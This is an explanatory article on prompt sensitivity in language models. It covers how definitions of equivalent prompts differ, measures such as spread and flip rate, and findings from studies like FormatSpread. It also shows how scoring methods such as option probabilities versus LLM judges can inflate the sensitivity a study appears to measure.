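# Prompt sensitivity and paraphrase invariance in language models and text embeddings

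## What would it mean for a model to treat two wordings as the same?

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's output when its input text, the prompt, changes in form but not in meaning. For example, the model might give a different answer when someone rewords a question, adds a line break or lists the same four options in another order. The opposite property, paraphrase invariance, is giving the same answer to texts that mean the same thing. Engineers train text-embedding models for something close to this, because a search for "how do I fix a flat tyre" should find a page about repairing punctures. Prompt sensitivity matters for testing models, since a score that depends on the placement of a colon is a poor measure of ability. It also matters in decision theory, where description invariance requires that a preference between outcomes not depend on how someone describes them.

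All of this assumes some notion of when two texts mean the same thing. Most people have a rough idea of this, but it is hard to define precisely enough to test, and researchers have defined it in several incompatible ways.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of around 100,000 tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens based on its exact characters. Tran (2026) notes in *perturber*, which presents a software library of meaning-preserving edits, that a typo can split a familiar word into several rare pieces. The model then receives a different sequence of tokens, even though a human reader would see the same question with a typo in it.

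The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. These vectors are the hidden states. The one at the last position of the last layer summarises the context so far, in the account of *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), and the model predicts the next token from it. A final matrix multiplication turns that hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities:

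p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally probable. Once it has the probabilities, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding, usually called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

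In this example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3. A rewording that reduced this lead by slightly more than 0.3 would make greedy decoding choose "the" instead, and every later token would then follow from a different beginning. At temperature 1, the same change would shift each of the two probabilities by about six percentage points, too little to notice in a single reply.

Prompts often contain few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the real question. Jurafsky and Martin show two computer-science questions with their answers, followed by a third that ends in "Answer:". The examples change the context but not the model's weights. They seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and examples with wrong answers can still help. The form of a prompt can therefore have a legitimate effect on the model's output.

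An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Software usually compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Invariance, and four kinds of equivalence

Let f(x) be whatever a researcher measures about a model's response to a text x. Then f is invariant if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ are equivalent. The researcher still has to choose what to measure and which texts count as equivalent.

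How strict the requirement is depends on f. If f is accuracy over a whole benchmark, a model can pass even if it gets different questions wrong under each wording, as long as its overall accuracy stays the same. If f is the answer to each question, every answer must stay the same. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, go further and require the probability of any given response to stay roughly the same, P(y|x₁) ≈ P(y|x₂). A model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another gives the same greedy answer, but is sensitive by their standard. For embeddings, f is the vector itself, and the two vectors need only be nearly equal.

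Under the strictest standard of equivalence in common use, two prompts may differ only in formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of a prompt template and varied its punctuation, spacing and capital letters, using a formal grammar to define the permitted changes. They excluded synonyms to guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

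Paraphrase needs a looser test. A natural candidate is that two sentences have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible situation makes one true and the other false. For questions, the equivalent test is whether they have the same correct answer in every situation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to enforce something like this in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and threw out any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They then used the same model as an LLM judge, a language model that grades text, to check that both versions asked for exactly the same information. A separate model checked that each version entailed the other. Human annotators agreed with the result on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

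Other researchers require only the same intent. Chatterjee and colleagues count two prompts as equivalent if they were designed to elicit responses to the same underlying goal, even if they differ in spelling errors or template. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a task-based test, in which an edit preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing that a solver needs. This test allows edits such as adding a persona or an emotional phrase. When Tran had an LLM judge compare texts before and after similar additions, it often classified the message as changed, though it passed every formatting edit. I see no contradiction, because adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France changes what the speaker communicates without changing the correct answer. But a sensitivity figure from one study can include edits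 that another study would have excluded.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses another standard, requiring variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Adding a request to reason step by step therefore makes it a different prompt, however similar the question is.

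Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question leaves their wording unchanged. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the options so that each appears once in every position. Except with options like "all of the above", the rotated versions are about as clearly equivalent as two prompts can be. Invariance here means choosing the option with the same content, whatever its letter, so a model that replies "A" under every rotation has changed its answer every time.

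### Why exact synonymy is rare

Many linguists doubt that perfect synonyms exist. The Northwestern University lecture slides *vector semantics 1* give the example of "water" and "H₂O", which name the same substance, though "H₂O" would look odd in a surfing guide. "My big sister" and "my large sister" differ more. Abbé Gabriel Girard had already denied in 1718 that any language had synonymous words. The principle of contrast is the general idea that a difference in form brings some difference in meaning, if only in politeness, register or connotation.

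Test designers often find that near-synonyms differ slightly in meaning. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty, prompts models to imagine a creature. Its hand-written rewordings replace "imagine" with "picture" or "envision", and "creature" with "organism" or "living being". They avoid "extraterrestrial", which would make the request for something strange explicit, and "animal", which would narrow the category. Even so, "organism" suggests a bacterium more readily than "creature" does.

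In practice, equivalence is therefore a matter of degree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to LLM judges. The versions shared rather few words, but their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.93. Human annotators rated whether two versions required the same evaluation task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not comparable, but a rating of 76 is some way below full equivalence.

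Similarity in meaning comes in degrees, which also causes a logical problem for the definition of invariance. Similarity is not transitive, so a long chain of small edits that each barely change the meaning can turn one question into a quite different one. A model that was strictly invariant to every edit would have to answer the first and last questions alike, because equality is transitive. For texts that are only nearly equivalent, one can reasonably require only that small differences in meaning produce small differences in output.

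Sometimes, too, a model should respond differently when the wording changes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were related. One prompt was neutral, and the others directed attention to support, to contradiction or to missing information. The models' judgments changed with the prompt. The prompts nominally set the same task, but a model that ignored their differences would be following its instructions less well. Vocabulary also carries information about the asker. Someone who writes "myocardial infarction" probably wants a more technical explanation than someone who writes "heart attack", though the facts about treatment should not depend on the term. Faghih and colleagues draw a similar distinction, accepting variation in summaries and creative writing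 but not in factual and mathematical answers. Questions with one correct answer are the fairest test of invariance, because their wording should have little effect on the answer.

### Four measures, and ten questions

The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the best accuracy minus the worst across a set of equivalent prompts. It depends only on the two extreme values, so adding prompts can never reduce it. The standard deviation across prompts uses every value. For example, accuracies of 60, 70, 70, 70 and 80% have the same 20-point spread as accuracies of 60, 60, 70, 80 and 80%, but the standard deviation is 6.3 points for the first set and 8.9 for the second.

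People who compare models may care more about how the models rank. *AlienBench* measures this with the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the models by score under each of two wordings and then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. If three models score 80, 70 and 60 under one wording and 70, 60 and 50 under another, the rank correlation is 1 even though every model has lost ten points.

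The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between equivalent prompts. It needs no answer key, and it counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy does not. Like the spread, it rises with the number of variants. Ok and colleagues tested open-weight models on all 24 orders of four answer options. The average flip rate was 38% across four rotations and 47% across all 24 orders.

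These measures can disagree badly. Suppose that a model answers ten questions under two wordings:

| Questions | Wording A | Wording B | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | 3 |
| 4–7 | right | right | 0 |
| 8–10 | wrong | right | 3 |
| Accuracy or flip rate | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Six of the ten answers flip even though the spread and standard deviation are both zero. The model answers all ten questions correctly under at least one wording, but only four under both. Ok and colleagues prove that accuracy under two orders of the answer options cannot differ by more than the flip rate, and the same reasoning covers rewordings. However, similar accuracy does not imply a low flip rate unless accuracy is also high, because each question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. The table contains six wrong answers out of twenty, so at most six questions could flip.

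Real results show the same pattern in milder form. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by 0–5%, while the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. The 13 models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are now old. Tran reports that swapping in easily confused words barely changed accuracy on any model but changed about fifty answers on each. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, so choosing the most accurate prompt doesn't guarantee a stable one.

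### Telling wording apart from chance

A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same wording. Suppose the model in the table always gets questions 4–7 right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other six right. Two runs of wording A would then differ on three questions on average. A researcher who ran A once and B once could not tell these differences from an effect of wording.

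One remedy is to remove the randomness, as Faghih and colleagues do by using deterministic decoding. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the standard deviation over 30 prompt variants at temperature 0 separately from the standard deviation over ten random seeds with a single prompt. A drawback of greedy decoding is that when two answers are nearly tied, a small change in their probabilities can switch the output from one to the other.

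Another approach is to split up the variance. Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 or 0 and divide the total variance into two parts, one from some questions being harder than others and one from the same question being answered correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. For the ten questions above, the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.06 comes from difficulty and 0.15 from changes within a question. About 71% of the variance is therefore within questions, even though the spread on this test was zero. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, their prompt component includes any sampling noise and is an upper bound, as they acknowledge. The noise can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variance within a single model is 10–34% of the total, which is a good reason not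 to judge a creative prompt by one output.

The cleanest control is to repeat the identical prompt and see how often the answer changes. Ok and colleagues did this with three of OpenAI's closed models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on a plain repeat and 1.6% when the options moved. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%, a difference too small to separate from chance. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order, changing 16.8% of its answers on a repeat and 21.0% when the options moved. Most of Luna's 34% flip rate over four rotations would have occurred without any reordering, so that figure alone overstates how much its answers depended on the order of the options.

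## How much do wording and formatting change a model's answers?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's format could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points, though most tasks showed much smaller effects. Researchers have since tested newer models with synonyms, changed syntax and full paraphrases, and the average accuracy losses they report are mostly below ten points.

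### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues wrote FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent formats for a task and searches for the best and worst of them.

The formats come from a grammar that treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A joining string, such as a line break, connects one field to the next. The program can change the separators, the joining strings and the capitalization of the descriptors. In a list of options, it can also replace letters with Roman numerals, or round brackets with square ones. A prompt with "Passage:" and "Answer:" on one line might become one with "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -" on separate lines. If the original prompt uses the same separator twice, both must change together. Other rules exclude layouts that people are unlikely to write.

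These choices combine into many formats, and testing 320 of them on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls for a single task. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, or arm, and its payout is its accuracy on the full set of questions. Trying a format on a small batch of new questions is like pulling the arm.

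The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which format to test next. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, Beta(α + right answers, β + wrong answers), where α and β represent an initial guess about that accuracy. In each round it draws one random number from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch, and updates that format's distribution. Suppose α = β = 1 and one format has 15 right answers out of 20 while another has 10. Their distributions have means of 0.73 and 0.50. The weaker format's draw will be higher only about one time in twenty, so the program gives it few further questions but doesn't rule it out after one bad batch.

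FormatSpread uses half its budget to search for the best format in this way. It uses the other half to search for the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw and reusing all the results from the first half. In a trial with 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, it found a spread within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points.

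The main experiment tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each task. Across models and numbers of few-shot examples, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats, the median for LLaMA-2-70B was 17.1 points and the maximum was 87.6, so 76 isn't the largest figure in their paper. For GPT-3.5, which they had to score by a different method, the median was 6.4 and the maximum was 56.2.

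One of their tasks asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have been systematically favouring wrong labels with the colons.

There was no obvious way to predict which formats would work, and formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues also made two small edits in a row to a format and checked whether accuracy changed in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, which is what you would expect if the three accuracies were in random order. An engineer who keeps each small change that helps is therefore unlikely to reach the best format.

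Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different one. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain most of them.

### Rewording the instruction

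Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of prompts, which FormatSpread keeps fixed. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and a human annotator removed the 10–16% of paraphrases that were incoherent or didn't fit the task. For 14 more tasks, they used instructions that other researchers had written by hand. They tested 16 open models and ran a smaller experiment on four OpenAI models.

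Mizrahi and colleagues mainly studied whether rewording an instruction changes how models rank against each other. They used Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 if every instruction puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the orders become unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. The reasoning prompts all included an example of the answer format, which may have made the models less sensitive to wording. For 15 of the 25 tasks, the researchers could find two paraphrases that put the models in mostly opposite orders. Such a pair is easier to find when there are many to search, and 175 paraphrases make over 15,000 pairs.

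Changing a single word sometimes made a large difference. Falcon-7B succeeded 81% of the time when asked for a word that does not "contain" a given letter, but 19% of the time when the verb was "have". Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46. Every accuracy listed for this puzzle is a multiple of 1/26, so each was probably measured on 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet. With that few questions, a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a 62-point difference is far too large to be.

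The benchmarks' own instructions also did better than most alternatives. For the OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. This may be because the benchmark designers chose clear wording or because the models had seen that wording in training.

The results of these two studies show how badly a single prompt can mislead a tester, but they are poor evidence about any model in use today, because all the models tested are long superseded. The scoring is also disputed. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on many tasks, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) questions how much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from such methods.

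### Synonyms and syntax in newer models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 more recent models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite whole test questions, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words and changing the syntax, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered the models' scores by 7.72 points on average, and syntax changes lowered them by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammatical structure.

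This conclusion assumes that the synonyms preserved the meaning, but Kostić and colleagues' own example suggests otherwise. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of any theory, and changes a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows the theory could probably still pick the right option, but would first have to recognise a strange translation. The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms but didn't follow them here. Kostić and colleagues describe no human check of the results.

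The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD offers a rough test of this objection, because the rewriting model had to leave the words of the correct answer unchanged in the passage. Synonyms lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 3.4 points, and changes in syntax lowered it by 2.7. With these key words protected, most of the difference between the two kinds of edit disappeared. This evidence is only suggestive, because SQuAD also differs from MMLU in other ways. But the checked paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues, which altered words and syntax together, usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points.

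The rankings changed less than in the older studies. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the original and reworded tests (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax changes. Nearly all the models lost accuracy, but by similar amounts. On SQuAD and a set of open-ended clinical questions, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.93, and GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words.

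A changed answer could do the most harm in medicine. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, calls the unpredictability of models there "unacceptable", but the measured effects are small. The study gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models 100 exam questions under each condition. The "response rate" was 98–99% with the original wording, about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with changed syntax, a drop of two to six questions out of 100. It's unclear what this drop means. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses, yet counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure in a worked example and describes similar figures as accuracy in the conclusion. If the rate measures only validity, it cannot show that any diagnosis changed. Some of the synonyms are also doubtful. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is fair, but the study replaced "auscultation", the act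 of listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

### The ceiling on accuracy

Several researchers have found that models' answers vary less across prompts where the models perform better. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that answers every question correctly under every prompt cannot vary in correctness.

The sensitivity score of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, makes it possible to work out how much. They gave each question to a model with 12 different prompts. For each pair of prompts they took the absolute difference between the two results, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averaged over all pairs:

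S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / 66

where 66 is the number of pairs among 12 prompts. A model that is right under nine prompts and wrong under three disagrees with itself on 9 × 3 = 27 pairs, which gives S = 0.41. The average of S over all questions is the PromptSensiScore, or PSS. Zhuo and colleagues regard a model with a PSS below 0.1 as highly robust.

If a model's average accuracy is a, its PSS can be at most 2a(1 − a) × 12/11. This maximum is 0.55 at 50% accuracy, 0.35 at 80% and 0.20 at 90%. It falls below 0.1 above about 95.2%, so any more accurate model counts as highly robust, regardless of how its errors vary with the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues found that PSS fell almost linearly as accuracy rose on two multiple-choice benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The limit makes this fall unavoidable near the top of the accuracy range, but not in the middle, where a model could have 50% accuracy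 and a PSS of zero by always getting the same half of the questions right.

Accuracy doesn't limit the POSIX score of Chatterjee and colleagues in the same way. POSIX uses response probabilities, so it can detect a change that doesn't affect the answer and therefore doesn't affect the PSS.

The largest study of the link between quality and stability is *Beyond Prompt Engineering* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026). They took 12,000 instructions, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus responded to all of them, and an LLM judge, Grok-4-fast, gave each response a score from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 11 scores. The line that fits them best is

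mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD

On this line, an instruction with an SD of 5 has an expected mean of 88, and one with an SD of 15 has an expected mean of 77. The line accounts for 70% of the variance in the means. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law and suggest that quality and robustness share linguistic causes.

The limit of 100 points cannot force this result by itself. Scores with a mean of 88 could have an SD as high as 32, while the line gives about 5. But there's a softer kind of ceiling. Only some of the variants were ordinary paraphrases. For each instruction, two variants added irrelevant background, two made the request vaguer and two introduced typos and other mess. Suppose that the other five versions always score 93.6 and that these six score D points less, where D differs from one instruction to another. The mean is then 93.6 − 0.545D and the SD is 0.498D, which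 gives

mean = 93.6 − 1.095 × SD

This is almost exactly the published line. The real scores may not follow this pattern, but the example shows that a common top score and some damaging edits are enough to produce the "law" without any deeper link between good prompts and stable ones.

The judge may have added to the variation. It saw all 11 responses together, with instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. It also compared every response with the original instruction, so a response could lose points for suiting a vaguer request.

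One of Xie and colleagues' results does not fit a pure ceiling effect. They built a system that rewrites prompts with more technical terms and more explicit directions. For creative writing, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 9.1 to 4.3, while the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6. Under a ceiling effect, variation should rise as the mean falls. The likely reason is that the new prompts left less open, which makes responses more similar but also changes the request. In their coding example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for one that uses QuickSort.

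### Does a larger model vary less?

Early evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive was mixed. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size of LLaMA-2. Zhuo and colleagues found Llama3-70B the most robust of their eight open models, but Llama3-8B was also among the steadiest, and three sizes of Qwen1.5 hardly differed. In their tests, a single few-shot example reduced sensitivity, and larger models gained more from additional examples. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found larger ones less sensitive. Their measure tracks how the effects of word combinations change inside the model, so it doesn't directly measure changes in answers.

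Kostić and colleagues report the opposite for MMLU, where larger models lost more points to synonyms (a correlation of 0.84). Here the problem is a floor. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25% and has nothing to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. It is fairer to ask what share of its accuracy above 25% each model lost:

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
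|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Ministral 8B | 61.7 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 9.4 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |

On this measure, the larger model in each family lost less, although the difference for Gemma was slight. On SQuAD and the clinical questions, larger models lost fewer points even without the adjustment.

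Faghih and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared six sizes of Qwen 3 using checked paraphrases. They counted how often the result for the original question differed from the majority result across its paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this happened for 21.9% of questions with the smallest model and 13.7% with the largest. A ceiling effect can't explain the greater consistency, because accuracy rose from 20% to 65%, which leaves more room for results to switch between right and wrong. Letting the models reason at length before answering also made them more consistent. Still, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the largest model gave conflicting results on 16% of its sets of paraphrases, despite 94% accuracy.

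### Tests on frontier models

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write paraphrases that cause mistakes. A paraphrase received no reward if an LLM judge found that its meaning had changed. Otherwise, it received a higher reward if it led another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only factual questions that each model had first answered correctly.

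GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to a single paraphrase on 4.5–9.9% of these questions, depending on the dataset and the version of the paraphraser. Qwen2.5-3B itself did so on 30–48%. With five attempts per question, at least one paraphrase misled GPT-5 on 12–26% of questions. The failures seem to cluster on particular questions. On one dataset, a single paraphrase misled GPT-5 9.8% of the time. If every question were equally likely to produce an error, at least one of five independent paraphrases would mislead it on about 40% of questions, but the actual figure was 25%.

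These rates are for adversarially selected paraphrases, so ordinary rewording should have less effect. They may also include random variation, since identical requests can produce different outputs even with greedy decoding, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes. GPT-5 is also no longer a frontier model. Ok and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they reordered the options and didn't reword the questions.

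*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model would protect, such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. For a test in October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote ordinary paraphrases of 285 such prompts, and 262 of them passed a check by two judges. Four models answered each paraphrase four times, and none showed a statistically reliable change in how often it chose to protect the subject the study was tracking. These rates are averages, so individual choices may still have changed.

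## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring?

A short program usually decides which of a model's replies are correct, and it may accept an answer in one form but reject it in another. Rewording a prompt often changes the form of the reply, so a model can look sensitive to wording even when it gives the same answer every time.

### Three ways to score an answer

For multiple-choice questions, the program often ignores what the model would write and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options. If q is the prompt and a₁ to aₘ are the options, the program takes the model's answer to be

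ŷ = argmaxᵢ log P(aᵢ | q)

which is the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. Each aᵢ may be only a letter, such as "C", or the full text of the option. The log-probability of a full option is the sum over its tokens, which penalises long answers, so some programs divide it by the length.

In the second method, the model writes a reply and a fixed rule finds the answer in it, for instance by looking for a letter after "Answer:". In the third, an LLM judge is given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply's answer matches the correct one.

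The choice of method can matter a great deal. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that scored the same benchmark, MMLU, in different ways. These were some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Probability of the letter | Letter the model writes | Probability of the full option |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
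| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B is well ahead of Falcon-40B in the first two columns and behind it in the third. The programs also used slightly different prompts, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

Rules for matching text have a different weakness, since they can mark down a correct answer for its wording. NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, uses F1, which measures word overlap. Suppose the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". One of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. A rule that required an exact match would give zero. If a second prompt leads the model to write "50 years", the score rises to 1, as though the rewording had improved the model's reading comprehension.

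### What option probabilities miss

Comparing the probabilities of letters made sense for early language models, which only continued text. A chat model, however, may begin its reply with "Sure". Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.02 and "A" 0.01, and then writes "Sure! The answer is A." The scoring program compares only the small probabilities of the letters, so it records C even though the model answered A.

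Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that Llama2-7b-Chat's most probable answer letter differed from its written choice on 51% of MMLU questions. The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by letter probability and 41.0% when scored by its written answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the two methods disagreed on 13% of questions and the accuracies were less than two percentage points apart.

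In *Look at the Text*, an overlapping team (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) then checked whether written answers were also more stable. They added typos to questions and swapped words, then measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. With typos, Gemma-7b's entropy was 0.60 by letter probability and 0.40 by written answer. Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:", and its most probable letter disagreed with its written choice 57% of the time. For Mistral-7b, the two disagreed only 10% of the time, and the entropies were 0.32 and 0.34. So scoring by letter probability inflated Gemma's instability, but two thirds of its entropy remained when the written answers were scored instead.

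Scoring the full text of each option avoids the problem of "Sure", but the score then depends partly on how the option is worded. A model trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese will assign a higher probability to "ônibus" than to "autocarro", although both mean "bus". In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. They tested each model in its own language on a set of easy science questions. When scored by option probabilities, the English model got 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. When the models had to write their answers, they got 33.1% and 33.2%, respectively.

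Janeiro and colleagues propose scoring up to six phrasings of every option and keeping the most probable phrasing of each. This reduced the gaps between models with the same training content to under one point. They also report that rephrasing only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose the phrasing with the highest probability under the model. That choice favours the correct option even if the model has no knowledge of the subject, so rephrasing all the options is the fairer comparison.

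### Twelve templates and a judge

*Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues, makes the strongest case that scoring explains prompt sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, on school science, and GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science. The others were NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All the models used greedy decoding.

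Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, written with GPT-4o's help. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the reply format. One requires the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends in "Response:". A model that follows the first template starts its reply with "I", so its first token cannot be the letter of an option.

Hua and colleagues first scored the multiple-choice questions by option probabilities. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Gemma-2's written replies instead, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Under at least one template, then, the original scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy at chance even though most of its written replies were correct.

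The models' rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Models | Probabilities or rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
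| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates rank the models in exactly the same order. On GPQA, the correlation for the four open models is only 0.50, so a tester choosing among them would have reason to worry about the template. It rises to 0.90 when all seven models are included, probably because the closed models outscored the open ones under every template.

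Using a judge made no difference on MATH. The benchmark's scoring program uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equivalent, so it can accept a correct answer in several forms. A good scoring rule can therefore work as well as a judge, at least where equivalence is easy to compute.

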